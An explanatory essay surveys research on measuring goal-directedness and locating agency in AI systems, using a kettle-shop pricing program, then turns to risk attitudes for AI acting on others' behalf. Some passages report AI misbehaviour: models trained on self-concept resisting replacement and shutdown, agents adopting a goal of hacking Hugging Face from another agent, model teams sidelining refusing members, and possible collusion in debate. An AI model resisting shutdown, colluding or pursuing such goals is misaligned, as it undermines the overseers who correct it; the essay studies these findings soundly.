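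They also trained a small neural network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct on the reconstructed map. These mistakes may therefore have come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a weak goal, which nobody could have known from the moves alone. But the evidence that the model uses this map to choose its moves is incomplete. Overall, its moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one, and altering its activity in a single layer didn't change its moves.

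### Goals that fit anything

All of these measures must handle goals that fit any behaviour, such as the always-zero reward that made every pricing policy optimal. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) points out that describing a system as pursuing such a goal never produces a false prediction, because it produces no real prediction.

This kind of goal is fairly easy to exclude. In the agent-or-device test, total indifference makes all four price gaps equally good, so the ten-hour record is about a million (4¹⁰) times less probable than under the profit goal. Total indifference also scores zero on MEG and reduces Everitt and colleagues' formula to 0/0.

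Tailor-made goals are more troublesome. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, note that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if it applies to whole histories of actions. For example, the program's goal could have been to post exactly these ten prices in exactly this order. This goal fits the record as well as profit does and also gets a probability of 1/11, so only a lower starting weight can make it less probable than profit. MacDermott and colleagues avoid such goals by measuring goal-directedness towards outcomes, such as profit, and leaving out the actions themselves. They acknowledge that if actions count as outcomes, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score. Measuring how strongly a chatbot is directed at producing the text it produces would therefore be pointless.

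Both solutions require a judgement about which goals are worth considering. It seems reasonable to prefer "profit" to a list of ten prices, since we can't use the list to predict the price in the eleventh hour. But it is less clear how to choose between two sensible goals.

### In the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples give odd results under MacDermott and colleagues' measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). If there is no cheese in the maze, for instance, a mouse searching for cheese can't do better than one wandering about, so both score zero. This isn't a serious problem, because MacDermott and colleagues themselves say that a lack of evidence for a goal is not evidence that there is no goal.

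Their point about how finely we describe a goal is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it still want the cheese if it could eat it only tomorrow? The same problem arises with the kettles. "Make as much profit as possible" and "make as much profit as possible without ever charging more than €60" lead to the same prices on ordinary days, so a year of those prices would give both goals the same score. The prices would differ only if the most profitable price rose above €60, as it might when the water company told the town to boil its water.

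One could put the program in a simulated shortage to find out. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend realistic simulations, but for studying behaviour without attributing goals at all. There will always be situations that nobody thought to simulate, however. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives mathematical limits on how well one can predict an agent in new settings from its past behaviour, even assuming it acts on a model of the world.

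Rajcic and Søgaard also object that MEG treats a system as a lone agent in surroundings that don't respond to its plans. They imagine two mice after the same piece of cheese, each of which has to guess what the other will do. The programs that keep prices high at three competing shops are in a similar position. Each program looks bad at pursuing profit if we treat the other shops' prices as fixed, because it seems to be missing an easy chance to undercut them, but it looks very good at it if we include their reactions. Treating those prices as fixed would therefore hide the goal in just the case that a competition authority cares about.

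Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't settle the matter either. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to tell from each network's internal settings which task it had learned. They did no better than guessing. Different networks can do the same job in different ways. Their result concerns the stored settings of very simple networks, though, and Arghal and colleagues recovered a rough map from the activity of a much larger network as it ran. Rajcic and Søgaard also have the broader worry that a goal may lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse that searches for something yellow may be searching for cheese without representing cheese at all.

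They conclude that a score describes how well a system fits the model we use to describe it. They would still accept the measures as tools, provided that people state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

### As-if agency

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) start from the view that treating a system as an agent is optional. They study *as-if agency*, which means behaving as an ideal agent with certain goals and beliefs would, and leave open whether a true agent needs anything more. On this approach, a thermostat is worth studying even if it isn't a true agent.

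To describe a system in this way, an observer imagines a world that the system believes it inhabits and an event that counts as success. The description is permissible if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that imaginary world. The imaginary world need not match the real one, so the system may have wildly false beliefs.

McGregor and colleagues show that every system has at least one such description, and that if its behaviour involves no randomness, there is an imaginary world in which that behaviour is the single best one. For example, the fixed 50-cent rule can be attributed to an agent that believes it will lose all hope of success if it ever charges a different price, which makes following the rule rational. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), therefore questions whether anyone can distinguish agents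 from non-agents by their behaviour even in principle, and mentions Orseau and colleagues' test as an attempt to do so.

Even a sensible description of a system as an agent can attribute strange beliefs to it. Suppose an agent needs to place at least one order for kettles with a supplier. It orders on the supplier's website, which works 90% of the time, but gets no confirmation. If the site is working, the agent has already succeeded, so its next action matters only if the site is down. In that case only a phone call will help, so it should phone. An observer might reasonably conclude that the agent believes the site is down, though it could equally believe that the site is probably working. McGregor and colleagues prove that an ideal agent with this sort of goal will always act as if it had not yet succeeded.

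Their theorem doesn't refute the agent-or-device test, because Orseau and colleagues assume that every system has both an agent description and a device description, and ask which predicts better, given the starting weights. But the theorem does show how much the test's result depends on those weights. McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework has no way to rank permissible descriptions, and they doubt that the belief in losing all hope would ever help to explain a real agent.

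Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a stricter condition for an observer who can see inside the system. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe everything that matters.) The observer must translate each internal state into a set of beliefs. When new information arrives, the next state must translate into exactly the beliefs that Bayes' rule requires, and the system's actions must be the best ones given those beliefs and its goal. The beliefs must be consistent, but they needn't be true. This condition limits how one can interpret a given mechanism, though it probably excludes most real systems, which update their beliefs only approximately.

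### Whose goal?

Despite these qualifications, the tests are still useful. The rival's owner can list a few plausible goals before she looks at the prices, find which goal predicts them best, and check that goal against next week's prices. An engineer can compare two versions of a program on the same tasks to see whether the new one pursues its goal more strongly. Such comparisons work as long as the observer keeps her assumptions fixed.

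The vendor's fee is a share of the shop's revenue. If the program keeps choosing €27.50, which brings in more revenue, over €32.50, which brings in more profit, revenue explains its choices better than profit does, and the manager has a reason to contact the vendor.

But the manager can't learn from the test whether the vendor arranged this deliberately or somebody at the shop selected "revenue" in the menu, because the prices and the score would be the same either way. Similarly, a loyal clerk who sets prices to make money for the owner would score as high for profit as an owner who sets them herself. A high score is evidence that a goal explains what a system does, but not that the goal started with the system or belongs to the person using it.

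*Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example in which a goal did not come from any of the obvious sources. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and they got the goal from another AI agent, not from a human. Measuring how strongly the agents pursued the hack would not have shown where the goal came from. Finding the source requires a causal test, in which one changes something about the people or programs behind a system and sees whether the system's behaviour changes.

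## Locating the agent: designer, program, team or organisation

A causal test starts with a *causal graph*, a diagram in which each arrow runs from one variable to another that it directly affects. In the kettle shop, the price affects sales and sales affect profit:

price → sales → profit

An *intervention* sets a variable's value regardless of its usual causes. Suppose old records show that the shop sold the most kettles on the days when their price was highest. Perhaps rivals had sold out on those days, which would have raised both prices and sales. If the manager sets prices by rolling a die for a month, rivals' stock can no longer affect the price, so any remaining link between price and sales is the effect of the price.

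One can also intervene on a variable's *mechanism*, the way it depends on its causes. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, give the example of Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green. If somebody replaced his lawn with grass that needs less water, he would probably water it less. A change in what the sprinkler does to the grass would therefore change how he uses it. The consequences of his action influence the action, and in this sense he acts for a reason.

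### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Its first example is a firm that sets its price to maximise profit, and would change it on learning that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A machine with a stuck button is not an agent either, though it can pass Orseau and colleagues' agent-or-device test, which is based only on what a system actually does.

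Kenton and colleagues work through the case of a mouse on ice. It stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. It gets where it meant to go 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are:

Set off right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70  
Set off left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

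If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse gets where it meant to go only 25% of the time, the two results change places. A mouse that has learned this from repeated trials will set off left to end up on the right.

To find the agents in a system, an experimenter follows these steps:

1. List the variables and give each one a mechanism.
2. Change one mechanism at a time, keep the others fixed, and record which policies or other mechanisms respond.
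3. Repeat the change after cutting the changed variable off from its own effects. If the response continues, the system cares about that variable for its own sake. If it stops, the variable was only a means.
4. Cut the responding variable off from its effects. If it still responds, it isn't doing so for the sake of the consequences.

For example, if the mouse is equally likely to get the cheese wherever it goes, it has no reason to take account of the ice. Its position is therefore a means to the goal of getting the cheese. A variable that responds for the sake of a goal is a decision, and decisions and goals linked in this way belong to one agent.

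Kenton and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, the procedure identifies every decision, goal and agent correctly. Agents must always do what is best for their goals and know about each change, and the experimenter must be able to change every mechanism at will. These assumptions are realistic for a small simulation but much harder to meet in a company, though one can still use the procedure as a thought experiment.

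### Thermostats and the people who make them

Suppose somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known the heater would cool the room, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore treat the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

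For most systems trained by reinforcement learning, Kenton and colleagues consider the training process an agent, but in general not the finished policy. After training, the policy is fixed, and the system would follow a different one only if somebody retrained it in a different environment. They think it is important to consider how a system came about, even if doing so may seem inconvenient, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

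The way engineers build a system can also give it an unintended influence. Some researchers proposed that a recommendation system should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually build such a model from the clicks of past users. If recommendations affected people's opinions differently, past users would have clicked on different videos, the model would make different predictions, and the system would make different recommendations. The system's policy therefore depends on how it changes people's minds, which the proposal was meant to prevent.

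The procedure's result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. For example, a model might include a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself and whether its readings are correct. The blueprint is then a decision and correct readings are the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the experimenter leaves out only the blueprint, and the goal if they leave out only the readings. Each result is reasonable, because someone chose a blueprint in order to get a thermometer, and wanted a thermometer in order to get correct readings.

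This matters when people use a causal model to assign responsibility. When a model leaves out a decision, the procedure labels whatever that decision directly affected as a decision. If the shop's manager draws a graph with no people in it, the procedure may well identify the program as the one that decides, but this is no evidence that the manager decided nothing.

### Who adapts at the kettle shop?

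With the cheapest rival at €30, the self-learning program has settled on €29.90 instead of €29.50, and the shop earns about €79.20 an hour. Suppose a comparison website then starts to highlight any shop that is at least 50 cents cheaper than the rest. At €29.50 the shop still sells eight kettles an hour and earns €76.00, but at €29.90 it now sells only four and earns €39.60.

After one bad hour, the program's estimate for the higher price falls to €59.40, the average of €79.20 and €39.60. This is less than its €76.00 estimate for the lower price, so the program adapts by switching to €29.50.

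We can find out whether anyone else would have adapted only by stopping the program from adapting before they do. Suppose the engineer freezes the program's two estimates, making it like a trained system whose policy no longer changes. Suppose also that the vendor studies its customers' profits before each update and the manager reads the sales figures every Monday.

| What the model includes | Price before the change | Price after the change | Adapts |
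|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 50-cent rule | €29.50 | €29.50 | No |
| Self-learning program | €29.90 | €29.50 after an hour | Yes |
| Frozen program | €29.90 | €29.90 | No |
| Frozen program and vendor | €29.90 | €29.50 after the next update | Yes |
| Frozen program and manager | €29.90 | €29.50 after the next Monday | Yes |

So the learning program, the vendor and the company can all be agents, though they adapt at different speeds. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts, and to how many kinds of change, since agency comes in degrees along each of these dimensions.

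The kind of change matters most for the €90 kettle. Suppose the town introduces a fine for every hour in which a shop charges more than three times what a kettle cost. The program's estimates include only the profit from sales, so it keeps charging €90. The manager, who receives the fines, enters a maximum price of €60. The program is an agent with respect to what customers do, but only the company is an agent with respect to fines. A town that wants lower prices in the next emergency should therefore fine the company, or make the company include the fines in the program's estimates.

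Interventions can also help find the source of a goal. If the program favours revenue over profit, the manager can select "profit" in the menu and see whether the price changes. If it doesn't, the manager could offer the vendor a flat monthly fee instead of a share of revenue. If the next version of the program then puts profit first, the revenue share was probably the reason. But the vendor might change the program for other reasons at the same time, and a vendor who knows about the test may behave unusually well.

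### When several parts make one agent

The discovery procedure can go wrong when two agents share a goal. Kenton and colleagues describe a robot that tries to satisfy a human's preferences but can learn about them only by watching what the human does. Because their decisions serve the same goal, the procedure labels the human and the robot as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues call this a mistake and hope to correct it in later work. But some groups do behave like a single agent, so we need a way to identify them.

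*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, by Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, proposes that a group is a collective agent if we can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal. This requires two causal models. The detailed one includes every member of the group, and the simple one replaces them with a single agent. Three mappings connect the models:

- One lists the detailed variables that correspond to each simple variable, without using any of them twice.
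- One translates the values of the detailed variables into values of the simple ones. For example, it might add up the sales of three branches to get the company's sales.
- One translates interventions, so that a change to the members' circumstances or preferences becomes a change to the group's.

The simple model is a valid *abstraction* of the detailed one if it makes no difference whether we translate before or after the members respond. For every change *y* that we can translate:

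P_detailed(translated outcome after *y*) = P_simple(outcome after translated *y*)

If the company's costs rise, for instance, we can predict its new price by working out how each director and clerk will respond, or by working out what a single profit-seeking company would charge at the new cost. The company is a collective agent if both methods give the same answer for this change and for all other changes.

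Their main example is the *actor-critic* method in reinforcement learning, which divides a program into a critic and an actor. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest predicted reward. In a repricing program, the critic might predict a reward of €76.00 for one price and €79.20 for the other, and the actor would post the second price.

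Neither part's objective is to maximise profit. The critic's utility is minus the squared difference between its forecast and the actual profit, so a correct forecast of €10 scores as well as a correct forecast of €79.20. The actor's utility is the critic's forecast for the price it chooses, so an inflated forecast would also give it high utility. If demand changes but we hold the forecasts fixed, the actor keeps posting the same price.

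Together, however, the actor and critic choose the price that earns the most. When customers start to care about 40 cents, the critic's forecasts change and the actor's choice follows. Kenton and colleagues had already suggested that a simpler graph with one reward-seeking agent describes the pair accurately, though in less detail. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this graph is a valid abstraction in a small version of the problem, where the system takes a single action. An engineer who inspected the two parts separately might miss that the program as a whole has a reason to influence its customers, because their behaviour affects the reward.

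Having a common goal is not enough to make a group one agent. Suppose one program sets a shop's prices and another buys its advertising, and both seek the shop's profit. Low prices without advertising bring in €1,000 a day, high prices with advertising bring in €2,000, and the other two combinations bring in nothing. If the shop starts with low prices and no advertising, neither program can gain by changing only its own choice, so they may stay there indefinitely. A single agent in charge of both would choose high prices and advertising straight away. Jørgensen and colleagues use a game with the same structure to show that two agents with one goal may fail to form a collective agent. In this game, they do form one if each assumes that the other will respond to its choice in the best way.

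They also prove a result about when agency cannot arise at a higher level. If none of the parts that correspond to a supposed group agent's decision would ever change its policy in response to anything, the group isn't an agent in any interesting sense. For example, twenty copies of the fixed 50-cent rule, one for each product, don't become an agent when we call them the pricing department. The result doesn't apply to the actor and the critic, because both adapt.

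The proof requires the simple model to keep every distinction in the detailed model that the group's decision depends on. A simple model that merged "rival in stock" with "rival sold out" could make the fixed rule seem to change its policy, as it does to an observer who can't see stock levels. The result is also limited to groups whose relevant members never adapt. Jørgensen and colleagues present it as a first example and leave a fuller theory of when collective agents emerge to future work.

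### Five countries and three ways to vote

Most real groups are only roughly like a single agent. To measure how roughly, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution, up to a point, and suffer from the world's total. A citizen's utility is:

a × (own country's pollution) − b × (own country's pollution)² − d × (world's pollution)²

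The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* differ from person to person. The researchers then reduced *a* for many citizens, as a tax or a campaign might do, and worked out how the votes would change. In the simple model, each country is one agent with a utility function of the same form. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to translate the citizens' new preferences into the country's, and tested its predictions on 500 others.

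They compared three voting methods. Under *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences, payments give them an incentive to be honest, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. Under *median voting*, the country adopts the median of its citizens' preferred levels. Under a *random dictator*, a randomly chosen citizen decides. The table gives the average prediction error, summed over the five countries. The baseline predicts no change.

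| Voting method | Error, baseline | Error, countries as agents | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

The VCG result is almost guaranteed, because the sum of the citizens' utility functions has exactly the form that the researchers assumed for a country. Median voting is better evidence, because the middle voter's choices didn't have to look like those of a country with stable preferences. Under a random dictator, each draw can give the country a different goal, so the country isn't a consistent agent even though each dictator is.

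However, the baseline predicted no change, which is easy to beat if you know that a tax has reduced people's appetite for pollution. A neural network that predicted pollution directly, without attributing goals to countries, might have done as well as the agent model. The simulation therefore shows that treating a country as an agent can work, and that it works much better for some voting methods than for others. It does not show that this is the best way to predict what a country will do. The paper describes the simulation as a proof of concept that puts simplicity before realism.

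The same method could help with the three shops whose programs keep prices high. An investigator with copies of the programs could run them in a simulation, raise one shop's costs, and check whether a model of one seller maximising joint profit predicts all three new prices better than a model of three separate sellers.

### Candidates in a language-model system

Suppose the manager tells a language-model agent to sell off the kettles by March, and it starts offering discounts. The agent might be the trained model, the character the model plays, the model with its tools, a team of copies that share the work, or the shop that uses them. Researchers have run relevant experiments on trained models and teams, though mostly with simpler methods than the causal ones above. The case for the other three relies more on argument.

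**The trained model.** Unlike the frozen program, a language model whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) no longer change can still be told in its prompt that the world has changed. MacDermott and colleagues use Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others, and they think language models probably belong to the last and highest group. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, credit language models with less. They grade systems on how they generate actions, how they represent the effects of those actions and how they adapt. In their view, a driverless car has a model of what steering and braking do, but a language model has only correlations between prompts and responses. Both judgements are about language models in general, and neither comes from an experiment.

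Arghal and colleagues came closer to a causal test. They rotated and mirrored the grid on which a model had to find a goal square, and the model did about as well as before. But rotating the grid moves the goal without changing what each move does. A stricter test would be to tell the model that "left" now takes it right and see whether it compensates, like the mouse on ice. The result could still be hard to interpret, because Kenton and colleagues' proof assumes that agents always do what is best for their goals, whereas Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models they tested did not make full use of their abilities. A model that ignores the change may lack the goal, or it may have the goal but not use its full abilities to pursue it. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) offer a related causal definition of intention, which they use to infer language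 models' intentions from their behaviour.

The agent may be the character, since the same weights can produce a helpful shop assistant in one conversation and a pirate in another. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six ways to understand the self of an AI system: as its weights, a running instance, a collective, a lineage of models, a character, or a model in its surrounding software. It also discusses two proposals by Beckmann and Butlin. In the first, a candidate mind is a stretch of a single running instance during which the model's internal activity stays within the region that corresponds to a character. In the second, it is all such stretches across different instances of the same model. Both proposals require these regions to be distinct and stable, and Beckmann and Butlin consider the evidence for this preliminary.

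Asking the model would settle little, because training can change what it identifies with. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on short dialogues that described what "I" refers to, for example the weights, the running process or the goal. The dialogues expressed no preferences, but the models became more protective of whatever they had learned to identify with. Those trained to identify with their weights rejected a proposal to replace and delete them 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. The increase was 52 points for the running process but only 8 for the goal.

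The models that identified with their weights approved of a shutdown in 74% of responses if an identical copy would take over their work, but in only 18% if an unrelated model would. Hao and Ho measured choices between options in written scenarios, so the models might act differently with real tools. Their experiment also tested what a model takes itself to be, which is separate from what the agent is, just as a clerk may sincerely say "I am the company" without being one. But if 1,200 short dialogues can change what a model protects, developers can influence its loyalties, perhaps without meaning to.

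**The model with its tools.** Miehling and colleagues argue that even a fairly simple model can gain more agency by interacting with its environment and with other agents. This is plausible, because a model that changes a price and then looks up the sales can find out what its actions do, which a model without tools can't. But theirs is a position paper that proposes mechanisms without measuring how much agency the tools add. Tests such as Arghal and colleagues' don't measure this either, because the model already runs in a loop that carries out its moves and shows it the results. To separate the tools' contribution from the model's, one could keep the model the same, change what a tool does, and compare a version that sees the results with one that doesn't.

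**The team.** A team of copies of one model can behave very differently from a single copy. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single models and to teams built from the same model. Ten of the tasks asked for business advice, such as how a regional bank could increase its profits, and two involved writing software. On average, the teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the single model scored 2.92 points higher than the team on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Some of this gap arose because single models refused more often, but 2.27 points remained when the researchers excluded all refusals.

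This shows that we can't predict a team's conduct just by testing one of its members, but it doesn't show that the team is a single agent with worse morals. The explanation that Shen and colleagues give suggests a badly run organisation instead. Members worked on narrow parts of the problem and lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole, and when some refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on.

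Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for unity more directly. Ten copies of a model each guessed a number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The copies couldn't communicate, and after each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react alike, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they have to find different roles. Riedl compared plain instructions, instructions that gave each copy a personality, and instructions that gave each copy a personality and told it to think about what the others might do.

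Riedl then measured how well the current guesses of any three members predicted the group's next error. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, these guesses predicted it better than chance only in groups whose members had to think about the others. He concludes that these groups worked as integrated, goal-directed units. Yet they didn't succeed significantly more often than the other groups, and he used only one game. His measure also shows only that the members' behaviour is statistically related over time. It doesn't test whether the group would respond as one agent would if the effects of its guesses were changed.

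Jørgensen and colleagues have proposed, but not yet tried, using their causal method on teams of language models. They are particularly interested in *debate*, a safety technique in which two AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Debate could fail if the debaters colluded and became one agent with some other goal. Their theorem about parts that never adapt doesn't rule this out for most debaters, because language models adapt to what they read.

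**The deploying company.** Philosophers have argued that a well-organised company can itself be an agent, and the voting simulation supports the idea that its procedures determine whether it is one. But the simulation included no real people and no company that uses language models. A causal test of the shop would have to include both the software and the people who can overrule it. If a higher fine for overpricing leads the manager to enter a lower maximum price, the shop as a whole adapts, even though the model receives no information about the fine. If the manager has stopped reading the bills, the shop may have several systems that adapt to customers but no person or system that adapts to the law.

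## Whose attitude to risk the system should have

The manager and the vendor can both change how the repricing program works, and they may want it to take different risks. Suppose one price for kettles is sure to earn the shop €76 over the next hour, while a higher price has an even chance of earning €200 or nothing. A *risk-neutral* program considers only the average, so it posts the higher price, which earns €100 on average. A *risk-averse* program may give up some of the average to avoid ending the hour with nothing, and a manager who owes a courier €70 at noon may well prefer that. But the vendor runs the program in a thousand shops, and across all of them the higher price will almost certainly bring in more than the lower one.

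In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma calls this the *moral proxy problem*. She assumes that systems which can't bear moral responsibility act on behalf of people (Johnson and Miller's "tethering"), and asks which people. *Low-level agents* are those who would otherwise have made each choice themselves, such as drivers or shop managers. *High-level agents*, such as designers and regulators, can control the choices of many systems at once. A designer should consider one choice at a time if the system acts for low-level agents, but the combined result of thousands of choices if it acts for high-level agents.

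### A hundred rescues

Thoma imagines an automated rescue centre that can send a team to only one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average, so a risk-neutral centre would take it. Thoma thinks that many people, even with time to reflect, would save the one person, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. She finds it even harder to fault them if the chance of saving three is only 34%, though the gamble still has the higher average, at 1.02.

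Economists usually explain risk aversion by saying that each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. A second €100 may matter less to someone than the first, so a certain €100 can be better for them than an even chance of €300. That explanation doesn't work here, because the third life is worth as much as the first. The caution has to come from an aversion to risk itself, which Thoma calls *pure* risk aversion. Designers of AI systems usually specify how good each outcome is and then build the system to maximise the average, which rules out pure risk aversion.

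Other theories of rational choice do leave room for it. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which Thoma cites, values a gamble with two possible outcomes like this:

value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

Here *p* is the probability of the better outcome, and *r* is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the person is risk neutral. If r(p) = p², the gamble on three lives is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is less than 1, so the person chooses the certain rescue.

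Suppose a designer has to make a hundred such choices at once, all in the same way, and the outcomes are independent. Always choosing the certain rescue saves exactly 100 people.

| Chance of saving three | Average number saved by always gambling | Chance of saving fewer than 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 0.04% |
| 34% | 102 | 46% |

Thoma works out the 50% version and convincingly concludes that a high-level agent would be unreasonably cautious to refuse the gamble. But at 34%, the gamble saves fewer people than the certain rescues almost half the time, and it has about a one in eight chance of saving 84 or fewer. The designer would have to control about 27,000 of these choices before the chance of saving fewer people overall fell to 1%, and it is hard to imagine a rescue service that faces so many.

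These figures are consistent with Thoma's claim, which is only that the gamble is the better choice from a "sufficiently large" perspective. But they show that a designer's position isn't enough to require risk neutrality. The number of choices the designer controls, how much better the gamble is on average, and how widely its results vary also matter. A regional service that expects a hundred choices at 34% could reasonably be as cautious as a single coordinator.

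The argument also depends heavily on the assumption of independence. The gamble breaks even when the chance of saving three is one in three, so an estimate of 34% leaves almost no room for error, whereas 50% leaves plenty. If the true figure is 33%, always gambling saves an average of 99 people in 100 cases instead of 100, and repeating the choice only makes the loss more certain. Human coordinators would make different mistakes, some of which would cancel out, but copies of one program may all make the same mistake.

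One argument for gambling doesn't depend on repetition. Suppose four people know that one of them will be in the accident with the certain rescue and three in the other, but not who will be where. Each has a 25% chance of survival if the centre plays safe, 37.5% if it takes the 50% gamble, and 25.5% if it takes the 34% gamble. Each will either live or die, so even a very risk-averse person should want the higher chance. Thoma's later article *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) discusses the principle behind this, *ex ante Pareto*, which is that if everyone affected prefers one risky option beforehand, whoever decides for them should prefer it too. The argument is much weaker once the accidents have happened, because the person the team could certainly save then has a strong reason to object to gambling.

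### A million encounters on the road

In Thoma's other case, a self-driving car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway approaches a pedestrian stumbling at the roadside. A car carrying two people is coming up behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that it will kill the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills both people in the other car. The self-driving car's own passenger is safe either way.

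| | Average deaths, one encounter | Average deaths, a million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0.003 | 3,000 |
| Change lanes | 0.002 | 2,000 |

Thoma expects that many people facing a single encounter would stay in lane to rule out killing two people. Over a million independent encounters, changing lanes saves about a thousand lives, with a negligible chance of a worse outcome than staying in lane. A popular car might well meet a million minor hazards of this general kind, so in this case the numbers are large enough to favour risk neutrality.

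However, the case for caution is weaker than in the rescue example. Staying in lane is three times as likely to kill somebody, and its only advantage is that the worst outcome is less bad. Someone with the attitude r(p) = p², who chose the certain rescue, would value changing lanes at −0.0040 and staying at −0.0060, so they would change lanes. A person would prefer staying only if they gave special weight to very small chances of the worst outcome. Some people do, but this is a more specific kind of caution than wanting to save one person for certain.

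### Sharing responsibility for one setting

Many writers hold that designers and users share responsibility for what a system does. Thoma thinks cases like these challenge this idea. If the cars stay in lane because that is what drivers would choose, the designers share the blame for a thousand extra deaths that they could foresee and prevent. If the cars change lanes because that is best overall, a driver may share the blame for killing two people through a manoeuvre she would not have chosen. Thoma argues that anyone we hold responsible for a choice has some claim to have it framed from their own perspective. The car can't satisfy both the designers' claim and the driver's, because it has to either change lanes or stay in lane.

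In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) are more hopeful about sharing responsibility. They describe a range of arrangements between complete deference to the user and a single attitude fixed by the developer. For example, a developer could offer systems with different attitudes to risk, as pension providers offer cautious, moderate and aggressive funds, and publish how each system has performed. Users would then take some responsibility for the level of risk they picked, and the developer would be responsible for testing the systems and excluding reckless ones.

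This helps because it replaces one shared decision with two separate ones. But the conflict remains when the developer decides which options to offer. A carmaker must either offer "stay in lane", which allows some avoidable deaths, or leave it out, which makes the choice for the driver.

### User settings or mandatory ones

People who want users to choose a car's ethical settings usually argue that a mandatory setting would be paternalistic. Thoma points out that this assumes the choice was the user's to begin with. She finds it more promising to argue from political neutrality that governments and technology companies shouldn't impose one answer, because reasonable people disagree about how much risk to take. Both arguments seem stronger when users bear the risk themselves, as they do with their own savings. In the lane case, the passenger is safe and the setting governs risks to strangers.

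Gogoll and Müller, whose reply Thoma discusses, favour a mandatory setting because free choice can leave everyone worse off. Suppose a selfish setting lowers your yearly risk of death by one in a million, but everyone else's selfish settings raise it by three in a million. You are better off with the selfish setting whatever the others do, yet if everyone chooses it, each person's risk rises by two in a million. Drivers would therefore have reason to welcome a rule that required an unselfish setting in all cars.

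Thoma accepts this reasoning where one car's results depend on how the others behave, but it doesn't apply to her two cases, because other cars' settings don't affect the odds in any particular encounter. A mandatory rule would leave a cautious driver with the same odds and merely make her car take the option she rejects, so she has no reason of her own to agree to it. Anyone who defends the rule has to appeal to the total number of deaths.

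If users can't choose a setting and the designer doesn't know what they would want, *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* reports a rule that Buchak has defended: adopt the most cautious attitude to risk that is still reasonable. Buchak thinks nobody could fault you for being too careful on their behalf. Clatterbuck and colleagues disagree, because an adviser who is too timid deprives the client of a chance at something valuable. They argue that treating this missed chance as less serious than exposing the client to a loss already assumes a strong kind of risk aversion.

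Even when the user's attitude to risk is known, it isn't obvious that a system should copy it. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* argues that this depends on the kind of attitude. Some people may be cautious only as a strategy for getting what they want, and they lose nothing if a bolder adviser gets them the same thing. Others may dislike the gamble itself, and they have a complaint even if it turns out well.

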